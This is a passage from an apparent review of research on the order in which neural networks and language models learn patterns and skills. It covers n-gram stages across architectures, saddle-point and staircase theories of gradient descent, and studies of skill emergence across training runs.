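A model trained to predict the next word also stopped improving on the simpler clones first, and Rende and colleagues saw the same pattern with text from Wikipedia. The interactions can involve words anywhere in the passage, including the pairs with gaps that Belrose and colleagues left out to save memory, which brings the experiment closer to the theorem. The experiment's main weakness is that each clone starts as a real story and could retain traces of more complicated patterns. Rende and colleagues could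 not rule this out, although clones made with 70 passes gave very similar results.

For one artificial dataset, they also tracked how the weights in each layer changed. The data contained interactions among four items, and the loss of a three-layer limited network levelled off first at the best value achievable with pairs and then at the best value achievable with triples. During the first plateau, only the last layer's weights had changed much. The middle layer's weights changed next, and the first layer's changed near the end. In this case the layers developed in the same sequence as the behaviours, but the network was designed so that each extra layer lets it handle interactions among more items.

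### The same phases in three architectures

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) is the broadest test so far, covering 1,418 checkpoints. These come from the Pythia models, an open set of GPT-2 models, and six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models trained for the paper. Mamba and RWKV carry forward a running summary of the text, whereas a transformer's attention heads can access earlier positions directly. For each random seed, one model of each of these three types received the same text in the same order, so differences between them should mostly come from the architecture.

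Michaelov and colleagues collected about 78,000 words from web pages, each in a sentence that did not appear in the training texts. At every checkpoint, they compared the network's log probability for each word with the log probabilities from n-gram models for n = 1 to 5. Many five-word sequences never occur even in a huge text, so when a sequence was missing, the n-gram model fell back on the last four words, then three, and so on.

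In all the models, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, then the correlation with each longer n-gram in turn. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, so the networks were moving away from the simpler predictions. From step 80 on, the predictions of the 18 specially trained models had a correlation of at least 0.93 with one another at any given step, even across architectures. This agreement is impressive, but some of it is expected, because any reasonable predictor gives common words higher probabilities than rare ones.

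Michaelov and colleagues then asked how much of a network's behaviour they could reproduce with a simple formula:

log p(word) ≈ a + b × (unigram log-probability) + c × (5-gram log-probability) + d × (semantic similarity)

Semantic similarity here means how close the word is in meaning to the average of the words before it, according to a separate set of word embeddings. The formula explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in the networks' log-probabilities, depending on the model, at the peak of the unigram stage, when the networks were doing little more than predicting word frequencies. The share it explained then declined, but never fell below 50%, even for the largest models.

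The weights in the formula went through three phases. First the unigram weight, b, rose sharply, while the 5-gram weight, c, dipped slightly below zero. Then b fell and c rose. Finally both levelled off. The n-gram models partly agree, and the formula handles this overlap better than separate correlations do because it includes both kinds of n-gram at once.

The similarity weight, d, became positive within the first 10 to 100 steps and stayed positive. Because the similarity measure uses all the preceding words, this early rise does not fit the idea that a network adds context one word at a time. The simplest version of the measure ignores word order, so the rise is consistent with the bag-of-words result of Choshen and colleagues. A rough sensitivity to topic may therefore develop alongside the first n-gram stages.

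Larger models ended with less weight on unigrams and more on 5-grams. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models keep relying on word frequency because they lack the capacity for much else. In the last phase, the formula fitted the largest Pythia models worst, yet these models were outperforming the smaller ones on standard tests, so they were probably using cues that the formula leaves out.

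The effect of size on timing is less clear. Larger models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones in the Pythia family, but later in the GPT-2 family. The evidence for Mamba and RWKV comes only from small models, with at most 169 million parameters, trained on about 2 billion tokens.

### Artificial languages and larger models

Networks may learn short sequences early because they are frequent, as Biderman and colleagues suggested, rather than because they are short. These results don't settle which explanation is right, and the two are hard to separate using n-grams because a short sequence is always at least as common as any longer one that contains it. For example, every occurrence of "the cat sat" includes an occurrence of "the cat".

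Two studies of transformers trained on artificial languages found different learning orders. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports that transformers first learn three-word statistics and later learn to use the grammar that generated the text. But *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) reports that transformers learned the most general, long-range dependencies first and more local ones later. They began by treating all the words in a broad category alike, and correctly predicted sequences that had never appeared in their training. Since a long-range dependency may relate only two positions, this is stronger evidence against the idea that models learn short contexts before long ones than against the idea that they learn relations between few words before relations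 between many. It also suggests that the order in which models learn English depends partly on the statistics of English.

The largest language model in the n-gram studies has 12 billion parameters, and larger ones have not been tested directly. One obstacle is again the shortage of early checkpoints. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used the open model OLMo-2 7B, whose first available checkpoint comes after 1 billion tokens. Pythia models had passed their low points on unigram and bigram text by about half a billion tokens. If OLMo-2 learned at a similar rate per token, its first checkpoint is too late to show either stage, though it might still show the peaks for longer n-grams. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) followed OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, but measured how much they compress information, not whether their predictions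 match those of n-gram models.

### Bigram predictions without a bigram table

A network can make the same predictions as a bigram model without containing a table that lists, for each word, what usually comes next. In the nine-word text about the cat and the dog, such a table gives "cat" a probability of 2/3 and "dog" 1/3 after "the". A network could get the same probabilities by sorting words into nouns and verbs and predicting nouns after "the" in proportion to their overall frequency, because "cat" is twice as common as "dog".

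The two mechanisms do differ after "cat", where the table gives "sat" and "ran" a probability of 1/2 each and a rule that predicts verbs by frequency gives them 2/3 and 1/3. But real networks never match a bigram model perfectly, and an average over thousands of positions does not show which mechanism is responsible for the remaining differences. The artificial-language result about broad categories makes the frequency rule a realistic possibility. A peak in bigram similarity also does not show which parts of a network produce it, since Mamba models, which have no attention heads, show the same peak as transformers.

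A network can also retain a statistic after its predictions have stopped matching it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) compared two Pythia models with a unigram model on Wikipedia text. The 410-million-parameter model's predictions were closest to the unigram model's at step 256, and the 1-billion-parameter model's at step 128. Both then diverged from it, but a linear formula could still recover each word's unigram log-probability from the networks' internal activity. Wang and colleagues point out that a network does not necessarily use information that researchers can read out of it. To show that a network contains a bigram mechanism, researchers have to find the parts that produce the predictions, as work on "bigram subnetworks" aims to do.

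## Why would gradient descent learn simple structure first?

Researchers have derived a learning order from the gradient descent rule for several kinds of small network, although the rule has no term for simplicity. They don't all mean the same thing by "simple", and in some cases the order depends on how strong a pattern is in the data rather than how complicated it is.

### Strong patterns come first in a linear network

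The easiest case to work out is a linear network with one hidden layer, where every neuron outputs just a weighted sum of its inputs. The hidden layer doesn't let the network compute anything new, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. But *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) shows that it does change how the network learns.

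Suppose a network has two uncorrelated inputs, x1 and x2, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and should learn to give 3x1 on one output and x2 on the other. In general, the correlations between inputs and outputs split into independent patterns called modes, each with a strength s. Here the modes are the two input-output pairs, with strengths 3 and 1.

To learn a mode, the network needs a weight a from the input to the hidden layer and a weight b from there to the output. It multiplies the input by the product u = ab, so u has to reach s. In suitable units of time, gradient descent with a small learning rate gives

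da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight grows in proportion to the other one. When both are close to zero, both grow slowly, even though the error is at its largest. If a and b start out equal, the two equations combine into one, which has an exact solution:

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

u(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u0)

Here u0 is the starting value of u. The solution is an S-curve that starts slowly, rises rapidly and levels off at s. Early on, u grows roughly like e^(2st), so a stronger mode grows faster. The table shows how much of each mode the network has learned if u0 is 0.001.

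| Time | Mode of strength 3 | Mode of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

The network has learned half of the strong mode at time 1.33, when it has learned only 1.4% of the weak one. It reaches half of the weak mode at time 3.45. Learning time is roughly inversely proportional to strength. (The ratio here is 2.6 instead of 3 because the strong mode has further to go from the same starting value.)

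This result depends on the hidden layer. Without it, a single weight w would follow dw/dt = s − w, and a network starting from zero would reach the halfway point of both modes at the same time, t = 0.69.

The exact solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the starting weights are small and already line up with the modes. Saxe and colleagues also simulated networks with small random starting weights learning 1,000 properties of 32 items related in a tree structure. The solution approximated these networks reasonably well, and even one with nonlinear neurons, though Saxe and colleagues warn that the nonlinear result probably depends on the task.

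This explains why a network would learn strong patterns before weak ones, but not why it would learn means before covariances. Both modes in the example are equally simple, since each relates one input to one output.

### Means before covariances in a single neuron

The single neuron that Refinetti and colleagues studied comes closer to explaining that. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, λ, and passes it through a smooth S-shaped function. The label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other.

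At each step, the change in a weight depends on the average product of its input and the neuron's error. If λ is 0 for every example, the neuron gives every example the same output, so the error depends only on the label. The change in the first weight then depends only on the average of y times x1, which is half the difference between the two class means. Covariances have no influence. Once the weight on x2 has grown, the output and the error vary with x2. The average for the first weight then includes the product x1x2, so the change also depends on the covariance.

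Refinetti and colleagues made this precise by writing the update as a series in powers of λ:

- The term without λ contains the class means.
- The term with λ contains products of two inputs, and so covariances.
- The term with λ² adds no new statistical information in their task.
- The term with λ³ contains products of four inputs, and so fourth-order cumulants.

The sequence for this neuron is therefore first, second and fourth order, with no third-order stage. The derivation assumes that λ is small, and the last step also assumes that each class is close to Gaussian. Refinetti and colleagues say that the analysis does not readily extend even to two-layer networks. In deep networks that learn their own features, the series also stops being a good approximation early in training, so it cannot explain the later stages that Refinetti and colleagues saw in image classifiers.

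### An argument from the Taylor series of the loss

Belrose and colleagues offer an argument that does not depend on the number of layers. They expand the loss L in terms of the input x around the average input μ:

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + (1/2) Σ Lij E[(xi − μi)(xj − μj)] + (1/6) Σ Lijk E[(xi − μi)(xj − μj)(xk − μk)] + ...

Lij and Lijk are derivatives that measure how the loss responds when two or three inputs change together. The first sum contains the covariances of the data, and the second contains the third-order moments. If the first few terms make up nearly all of the loss, changing the higher-order statistics of the data will hardly affect the loss.

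Belrose and colleagues expect the later terms of the Taylor expansion to be small when training starts. They take inputs between 0 and 1, so products of many inputs tend to be small. There are far more triples of inputs than pairs, but if the inputs are independent, the larger number of products roughly cancels out their smaller size. The factors 1/2, 1/6, 1/24 and so on then shrink the later terms quickly. During training, the derivatives become correlated with the moments of the data, and the later terms grow. Belrose and colleagues think it natural to suppose that the terms become important in order.

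They present this as intuition, and it rests on several assumptions. The series has to converge, and the high-order derivatives must not be very large at the start. The argument also assumes that pixels are independent, but neighbouring pixels are far from independent. The last step is the weakest, because it claims that the terms become important in order, which is almost what the argument was meant to establish. Their reason for this claim is that the early terms account for much more of the initial loss, so improving them lowers the loss most.

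### Pauses near solutions that need few units

At time 2 in the table above, the network has nearly finished learning the strong mode and has barely begun learning the weak one. It is close to a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction. The gradient is small near a saddle point, so training slows down and the loss plateaus.

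*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) develops a general theory of learning in which a network moves from one saddle to the next. In this theory, a solution is simple if a network can express it with few units, which can be neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads.

The theory starts from the fact that large networks contain the solutions of smaller ones. Take the best possible network with one hidden neuron, and add a second neuron whose weights are all zero. The output stays the same, and the gradient is still zero. The first neuron is already optimal on its own, and the second neuron's input weights can change only if its output weights are nonzero, and vice versa. The new network could usually do better with both neurons active, so this point is a saddle. A wide network has such saddles for one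 active neuron, two, three and so on.

A large network can also behave like a small one for a long time. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so a hundred identical neurons are worth only one. It remains to explain why training would bring a network near such a state, and Zhang and colleagues found two different reasons:

- In linear networks, it happens because of the data. The strongest mode grows fastest in all the neurons at once, so for a while they all carry the same pattern.
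- In networks whose units depend on the square of their weights, including a simplified form of attention, it happens because of the starting weights. A basic version of the growth equation is dv/dt = v², which gives a large advantage to whichever unit is ahead. If two units start at 0.02 and 0.01, the first reaches 1 at time 49, when the second is still at about 0.02.

In the simplified attention model, chance determines which head develops first. Two training runs could therefore learn the same things in the same order but use different heads.

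Zhang and colleagues tested several predictions in simulations. When they gave all modes the same strength, the linear network learned them together and only the initial plateau remained. The simplified attention model still had plateaus, but they were shorter. Adding attention heads also shortened its plateaus, while adding neurons made little difference to the linear network. Larger random starting weights made the stages less distinct, and networks that start with very large weights generally have no saddle-to-saddle stages. With intermediate starting weights, the plateaus were hard to see but the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex, so a network can learn in order even when its loss curve is smooth.

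Their analysis of how the weights move covers only two-layer networks with linear or quadratic units. Many deep networks behaved similarly in simulations, but networks with the common tanh function probably do not, in general, move from saddle to saddle. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved a result about the first stage in deep networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their summed input is negative. Such a network starts near a saddle if its initial weights are small. Along the best direction of escape, one pattern dominates the weights of the deeper layers. In layer ℓ it is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other, so in layer 16 it is at least twice as strong.

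If Zhang and colleagues have found all the saddles that matter, a plateau would mean that the network was temporarily computing something a smaller network could compute, which would be evidence about the mechanism. They say it is an open question whether their list is complete.

### Predicting which feature comes next

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turned the idea into a procedure for predicting what a two-layer network will learn, and when. They divide the neurons into dormant ones, with weights near zero, and active ones. The procedure repeats three steps:

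1. Every dormant neuron turns towards a pattern that correlates well with the network's remaining error. The better the correlation, the faster the neuron grows.
2. The first dormant neuron to reach a certain size becomes active.
3. The active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling, which leaves a new remaining error.

They applied this to modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 20 hours, 15 + 10 gives 5. Interpretability researchers have often found that networks trained on this task represent numbers as waves, or Fourier features, and add them by rotating around a circle.

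This version of the task represents each number as a shifted copy of one list of 20 values. Kunin and colleagues built the list from waves with 1, 3 and 5 cycles, and gave them Fourier coefficients (which measure each wave's strength) of 10, 5 and 2.5. A network with 18 neurons learned the waves from strongest to weakest, at close to the predicted times.

The strongest wave also had the lowest frequency, so spectral bias could also explain the result of this experiment. But the theory predicts that the order depends only on the size of the coefficients, so if the wave with five cycles had the largest coefficient, the network should learn it first. The theory's minimum waiting time is inversely proportional to the cube of the coefficient, so halving a coefficient makes this minimum eight times as long if nothing else changes.

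Most earlier work on modular addition used one-hot encoding, which represents each number as a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. All the waves that make up such a list are equally strong, so the theory gives no reason for any of them to be learned first. If one frequency appears before another in such a network, the order probably reflects the random starting weights of that run.

The procedure applies to two-layer networks that start with very small weights. Kunin and colleagues proved that it matches gradient descent, but only for one very simple type of network, and their analysis of modular addition assumes that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once. They also point out that real loss curves often have no visible steps, though many small steps could add up to a smooth curve.

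*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to sequences of operations, such as the moves of a Rubik's Cube or the rotations and reflections of a polygon. Two-layer networks again learn one component at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the operations. But a two-layer network combines the whole sequence at once, and the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with sequence length. A recurrent network can combine the operations one by one, and a deeper network can combine them in pairs. Networks can therefore solve the same task by several mechanisms, and the proof about learning order covers only the two-layer one.

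### Why a transformer might pause at shorter n-grams

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, looked for similar stopping points in transformers. In their task, a different random n-gram model generates each sequence, so the network cannot memorise what usually follows a token. It has to find where the most recent tokens appeared earlier in the sequence and count what came next. An induction head does this using only the most recent token.

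With the right weights, a two-layer transformer can predict the next token from the n-grams in its context. One head in the first layer copies the token one place back, another copies the token two places back, and so on. The second layer finds positions where these copies match the most recent tokens and averages the tokens that followed. Switching off the heads that copy more distant tokens makes the network predict from a shorter n-gram.

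Varre and colleagues proved that the gradient is almost zero at these shorter n-gram solutions. The network already makes the best prediction it can from the tokens it uses. A tiny change to the weights would affect its predictions only through those same tokens, so it would not help.

In an experiment with five tokens and a 3-gram task, both first-layer heads initially spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens. At the next plateau, both attended to the previous token. Then one of them shifted to the token two places back, and the loss fell again.

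The proof applies to a simplified transformer without MLPs, in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. It identifies points where training could pause, but not the path training takes between them. Varre and colleagues note that a network that uses only the token two places back, and ignores the nearest one, can also be near a stationary point. In their artificial task, the nearest token is no more important than the others. The theorem therefore helps explain why training pauses at shorter n-grams, but not why a network would learn to use the nearest token first.

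### Staircases and leaps

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied how long a network needs to learn combinations of inputs. There are d inputs, each randomly +1 or −1, and the correct output depends on only a few of them. The network has to find out which ones. Consider two possible targets:

f = x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3

g = x1x2x3

For g, as in the earlier three-input example, means and covariances don't help, so the network has to find all three inputs together. For f, x1 is correlated with the output on its own. Once the network responds to x1, x2 becomes easier to find, because x2 raises the output on average when x1 is +1 and lowers it when x1 is −1. Then x3 becomes easier to find in the same way. Functions like f are called staircases.

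To measure this, Abbe and colleagues define the leap of a function. When the function's terms are ordered so that each adds as few new inputs as possible, the leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one term adds. The leap is 1 for f and 3 for g. It is also 3 for x1 + x1x2x3x4, because the second term adds three new inputs.

Their main conjecture is that a function with leap L takes about d^max(L−1, 1) training steps, if every step uses one new example. Each step involves all d inputs, so the total computation is about d^max(L, 2). With 1,000 inputs, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this gives:

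| Target | Leap | Training steps | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 | 1 | 1 thousand | 1 million |
| x1x2x3 | 3 | 1 million | 1 billion |

So the network learns the longer formula about a thousand times faster. The speedup can be much larger. Learning the product of six inputs alone would take about 10^15 steps, but adding the product of the first three inputs to the target would cut this to about a million.

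The order of a statistic is therefore not enough to predict how late a network will learn it. Both targets contain the same term x1x2x3, but in f the network can build up to it from lower-order terms. Those terms work somewhat like prerequisites, although ruling out a mechanism on these grounds requires further assumptions.

Abbe and colleagues illustrated the theory with a two-layer network that had 100 inputs and 300 neurons. The target had four terms, which were products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, and each term contained all the inputs of the one before. The network learned the terms in that order, with plateaus in between.

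The formula is still a conjecture for networks in general, and the conjecture allows rare exceptions. The proved version covers two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and a limited class of functions, and it uses a modified training procedure that trains the layers separately. The proof of stage-by-stage learning covers only targets whose leaps get larger as training goes on. *The merged-staircase property* (2022), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, gave a necessary and nearly sufficient condition for two-layer networks to learn a function in a number of steps proportional to d.

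Two of the assumptions matter especially for real data: the inputs are independent, unlike pixels or words, and the network never sees the same example twice. Abbe and colleagues think that a network that reuses its examples could learn from about d^max(L/2, 1) of them. For x1x2x3, this would be about 32,000 instead of a million.

### Simple patterns or common ones?

Biderman and colleagues suggested that networks may favour common patterns rather than simple ones, and that common patterns in nature tend to be of low order. Some theory supports this. In the linear networks that Zhang and colleagues analysed, a pattern's initial growth depends on its correlation with the output, averaged over the whole training set. A pattern that appears in few examples has a low average correlation, however simple it is.

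Suppose a linear network learns the target x1 + x2x3 and receives the product x2x3 as a ready-made input. The input x1 is 0 in 99% of examples and +1 or −1 in the rest, while the product is 0 in half of the examples and +1 or −1 in the other half. If the two terms are independent and average zero, their average correlations with the target are 0.01 for x1 and 0.5 for x2x3. The product's initial growth rate is therefore 50 times as high, and the network learns this common second-order pattern long before the rare first-order one.

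An ordinary network would have to construct the product itself, which takes extra time, so the complex pattern would have to be common enough to make up for the delay. This could easily happen in language, where "of the" is much more common than "lollipop". A network might learn that "the" often follows "of" before it learns how rare "lollipop" is. The sequence from unigrams to bigrams describes an average over many words, so individual words don't have to follow it.

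But frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because complexity can delay learning even when patterns are equally common. In the staircase function, all three terms are present in every example and have the same size, yet the theory predicts that the network learns x1 first. When x1x2x3 is the whole target function, it determines the output in every example, but it should take about a thousand times as many steps to learn as a target of x1 alone.

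The simulations with equal mode strengths partly test the frequency idea, because they changed the strength of the patterns without making any of them more complex. That alone removed the learning order in the linear network. But strength is not quite the same as frequency, since a rare pattern with a large effect can be as strong as a common one with a small effect. A more direct test would be to train ordinary nonlinear networks on several versions of the same data, making a simple pattern rarer each time, and see how rare it must be before the networks learn a more complex pattern first.

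## Do skills appear in the same order in every model and training run?

Transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models all match the frequencies of single words before those of word pairs. Large language models also tend to acquire skills, such as forming plurals or translating a word, in a roughly similar order, even though skills might not be expected to follow a common order because each can depend on many statistics at once. There is less agreement among the circuits behind the skills.

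### 91 tasks in ten language models

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed the "implicit curriculum hypothesis", which holds that language models acquire skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations built from them. To test it, they wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. The simple tasks include copying a string, turning "run" into "running" and naming a country's capital. The composite tasks chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards ("olleh").

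They tested ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, from four families trained on different data. A task's emergence time was the first checkpoint at which the model's accuracy passed a threshold, which was 80% in the main comparison. Liu and colleagues then compared the order of tasks in each pair of models using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

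Here n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's ranks in the two models. ρ is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated orders, and −1 for opposite orders. If two models learn four tasks in the same order except that two neighbouring tasks are swapped, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

Across the 45 pairs of models, the correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Copying and simple coreference (working out whom "she" refers to) came early in every model. Changing letters to upper or lower case came next, followed by plurals and "-ing" forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally a long tail of harder tasks. The lowest correlation was between the largest OLMo-2 model and the smallest Pythia model, which differ in size, data and generation.

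With a mean of 0.81, about four in five pairs of tasks come in the same order in both models, if the ranks follow a roughly bell-shaped pattern. The other fifth come in opposite orders, so the broad sequence is predictable, but the order of two neighbouring tasks often isn't.

### Agreement about timing or about difficulty?

The result depends heavily on the definition of emergence. Liu and colleagues also tried a relative threshold, which a model passes when it reaches a certain fraction of its own best score on a task. They compared the definitions on 36 pairs of models:

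| Definition of emergence | Mean correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 50% of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Liu and colleagues think relative thresholds are misleading because they depend on how good each model eventually becomes. Suppose the threshold is 80% of the accuracy a model eventually reaches. A weak model that never gets more than 10% of translations right passes it at 8%, perhaps very early, although it can't really translate. A model that ends at 95% has to reach 76%.

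This is a fair objection, but absolute thresholds have the opposite problem. Suppose a model improves on two tasks at the same rate relative to its final scores, which are 75% and 95%. With an 80% threshold, only the second task counts as learned. If another model also scores lower on the first task, the two models will show the same order even though neither learned one task before the other. Liu and colleagues tied all the tasks a model never learned for last place, and composite tasks that involve reversing a word usually stayed at zero. Shared failures like these also raise the correlation. Some of the 0.81 correlation is therefore probably due to the same tasks being hard for different models, which is a real regularity but not the same as a shared learning order.

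### Do composite skills wait for their components?

Liu and colleagues built each composite task from known components, so they could check whether the components emerged first. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in 3 cases before both. All three of those cases involved the task of giving the first letter.

This may be because the composite versions are easier, judging by the example questions. In the simple version of the first-letter task, the model is given a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", and has to answer "t", while in the composite versions it is given a single word, such as "AFGHANISTAN", and has to answer "a". In another composite task, the model has to give the first letter of the Spanish translation of an English word. For "hello" the answer is "h", from "hola", but a model that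 skipped the translation would also get it right.

The inversions are therefore weak evidence that a model can combine two skills it doesn't have. They do show that a network can solve a composite task without having a component skill in the form that researchers test. Liu and colleagues say that the dependencies describe how they designed the tasks, not how the models work inside.

The 54 cases that fit the hypothesis include ties, so they don't all show the component emerging before the composite task. Liu and colleagues took about 20 checkpoints from up to the first trillion tokens of each model's training. They report a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, although 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. If a model learned a component after 21 billion tokens and the composite task after 39 billion, checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion would show both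 emerging together. They would show the same thing if the order were reversed. The method can separate skills that appear far apart, but not the steps of a rapid sequence early in training.

For each task, Liu and colleagues also averaged a model's internal activity at the end of the prompt over the questions it answered correctly. Tasks with similar averages tended to have similar learning curves. They used this similarity to predict the learning curves of held-out composite tasks, with a mean R² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. When they predicted from simple tasks alone, the typical error grew by 0.135 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, so knowing when a model learns the components is apparently not enough to predict when it will learn to combine them.

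### A long wait between the components and the combination

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured that delay on a single task. Each prompt contains examples from a made-up language. In one prompt, "big" adds the ending -an to a word, "small" adds -ek, "one" adds -lu and "many" adds -dor. The examples show how to say "big one", "big many" and "small one", and the model has to produce "small many" for the new word "glev", which is "glev-ek-dor". A model that copies from the closest example, "small one", answers "glev-ek-lu". The endings change in every prompt, so the model can't memorise them.

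Yang and colleagues fitted curves to the scores of OLMo-2-7B's checkpoints and recorded when each curve crossed a threshold:

| Ability | Threshold | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the new word | 85% | 11 billion |
| Add the right ending for the first feature (big or small) | 70% | 76 billion |
| Write combinations shown in the prompt | 50% | 224 billion |
| Add the right ending for the second feature (one or many) | 70% | 338 billion |
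| Choose the missing combination from four options | 25% (chance) | 1,464 billion |
| Write the missing combination without options | 15% | 3,586 billion |

The model could do every component more than a trillion tokens before it chose the missing combination more often than chance. The thresholds for the composite ability are lower than those for the components, so equal thresholds would make the gap longer. A larger model, OLMo-2-13B, showed a similar gap. Pythia-1.4B learned to copy the word, add the first ending and write the combinations shown in the prompt, but it never learned the missing combination during its 300 billion tokens of training.

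OLMo-2-7B began to process the task differently long before its accuracy rose above chance. Yang and colleagues blocked the model's attention either to the ending in the closest example or to the word in the question that asks for "many", and measured how much each block changed the model's preference between the copied and the correct answer. The closest example mattered more early in training, but the word in the question came to matter more between 336 and 630 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues had suggested that a circuit for the task plausibly forms when a model passes an absolute accuracy threshold, but in this case at least part of the change came much earlier.

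Yang and colleagues looked for the same shift in 17 series of checkpoints, seven of which ended above chance. OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-3-7B and Comma met all six of their criteria for the order. OLMo-2-13B and SmolLM3 followed it less neatly. In OLMo-2-13B the balance shifted back for a while, and in SmolLM3 the closest example later regained influence. Marin-8B had already made both changes by its first public checkpoint, so their order is unknown. The clearest exception was an older model, OLMo-7B-0424, whose fitted accuracy passed chance at 1.6 trillion tokens, although the two influences stayed roughly equal until 2.3 trillion.

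Changing the format of the task also reversed the order in which the model learned the components and the combination. When Yang and colleagues replaced the endings with short codes, OLMo-2-7B passed the threshold for choosing the missing combination at 143 billion tokens and for writing it at 131 billion, but didn't pass the threshold for writing combinations already in the prompt until 815 billion. The threshold for the missing combination was lower, which may explain some of this reversal. But the same model took ten times as many tokens to choose the missing combination with word endings as with codes, so when a model learns to compose depends a great deal on what it has to compose.

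When Yang and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B directly on the word-ending task, the shift in control and the rise in accuracy came within about 20 steps of each other, and in some measurements accuracy rose first. They conclude that the long delay is a property of ordinary pretraining, not of the task.

### One mechanism with different circuits

All these comparisons measure when a behaviour appears, or when a word in the prompt gains influence. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studies networks small enough that the circuits themselves can be identified. Its tasks come from group theory, the mathematics of operations that can be applied one after another. In one task, the operations are the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must give the single rearrangement c that has the same effect as doing both.

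The networks solved this with matrices. A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix ρ to every operation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two operations. The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

score(c) = trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)

The trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, is largest when c is the correct answer, because the three matrices then cancel out. A group has several basic representations, each of which gives a separate circuit. A network can use any selection of these circuits and add up their scores.

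The simplest useful representation for five objects is the sign representation, which assigns +1 to a rearrangement made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number. By itself, it can only narrow the 120 possible answers to 60. The "standard" representation uses 4-by-4 matrices and can identify the answer uniquely.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four random seeds each, and found this same mechanism every time. But the networks differed in which representations they used, how many they used, and the order in which they learned them, even when only the random seed changed. In their abstract, they call the circuits and their order "arbitrary".

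That claim is a little too strong for their data. In 50 training runs on the five-object task, the networks consistently learned the sign representation first. In the run they studied most closely, it appeared at around epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and the standard representation appeared at around epoch 50,000. Representations with smaller matrices generally came earlier, though not always. The randomness was clearest among representations of similar complexity. For example, two representations use 4-by-4 matrices, and most networks learned the standard one, but some learned the other.

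### Ten training runs of the same language model

Models from different families differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much of the variation is due to chance. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each. Including the original, each size has ten runs, all with different starting weights and a different ordering of the training text.

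The runs followed a very similar broad timetable. Performance began to rise at around step 1,000, and most of the linguistic information that the researchers could read out of the models was there by step 10,000. The researchers also divided each run into stages using only statistics of the weights, such as their overall size. In the 160-million-parameter models, the first stage change came at step 2,000 in all ten runs and the second at about step 18,000, give or take 800. The 410-million-parameter models were less regular. Two had sudden jumps in loss and ended up performing worse, and the timing of the early stages varied a lot even among the other eight.

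The runs agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found that it settled at about 0.5. If two runs would give the same answer to 25% of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they actually give the same answer to 62.5%. Two runs can therefore reach the same accuracy at the same time while getting different questions right.

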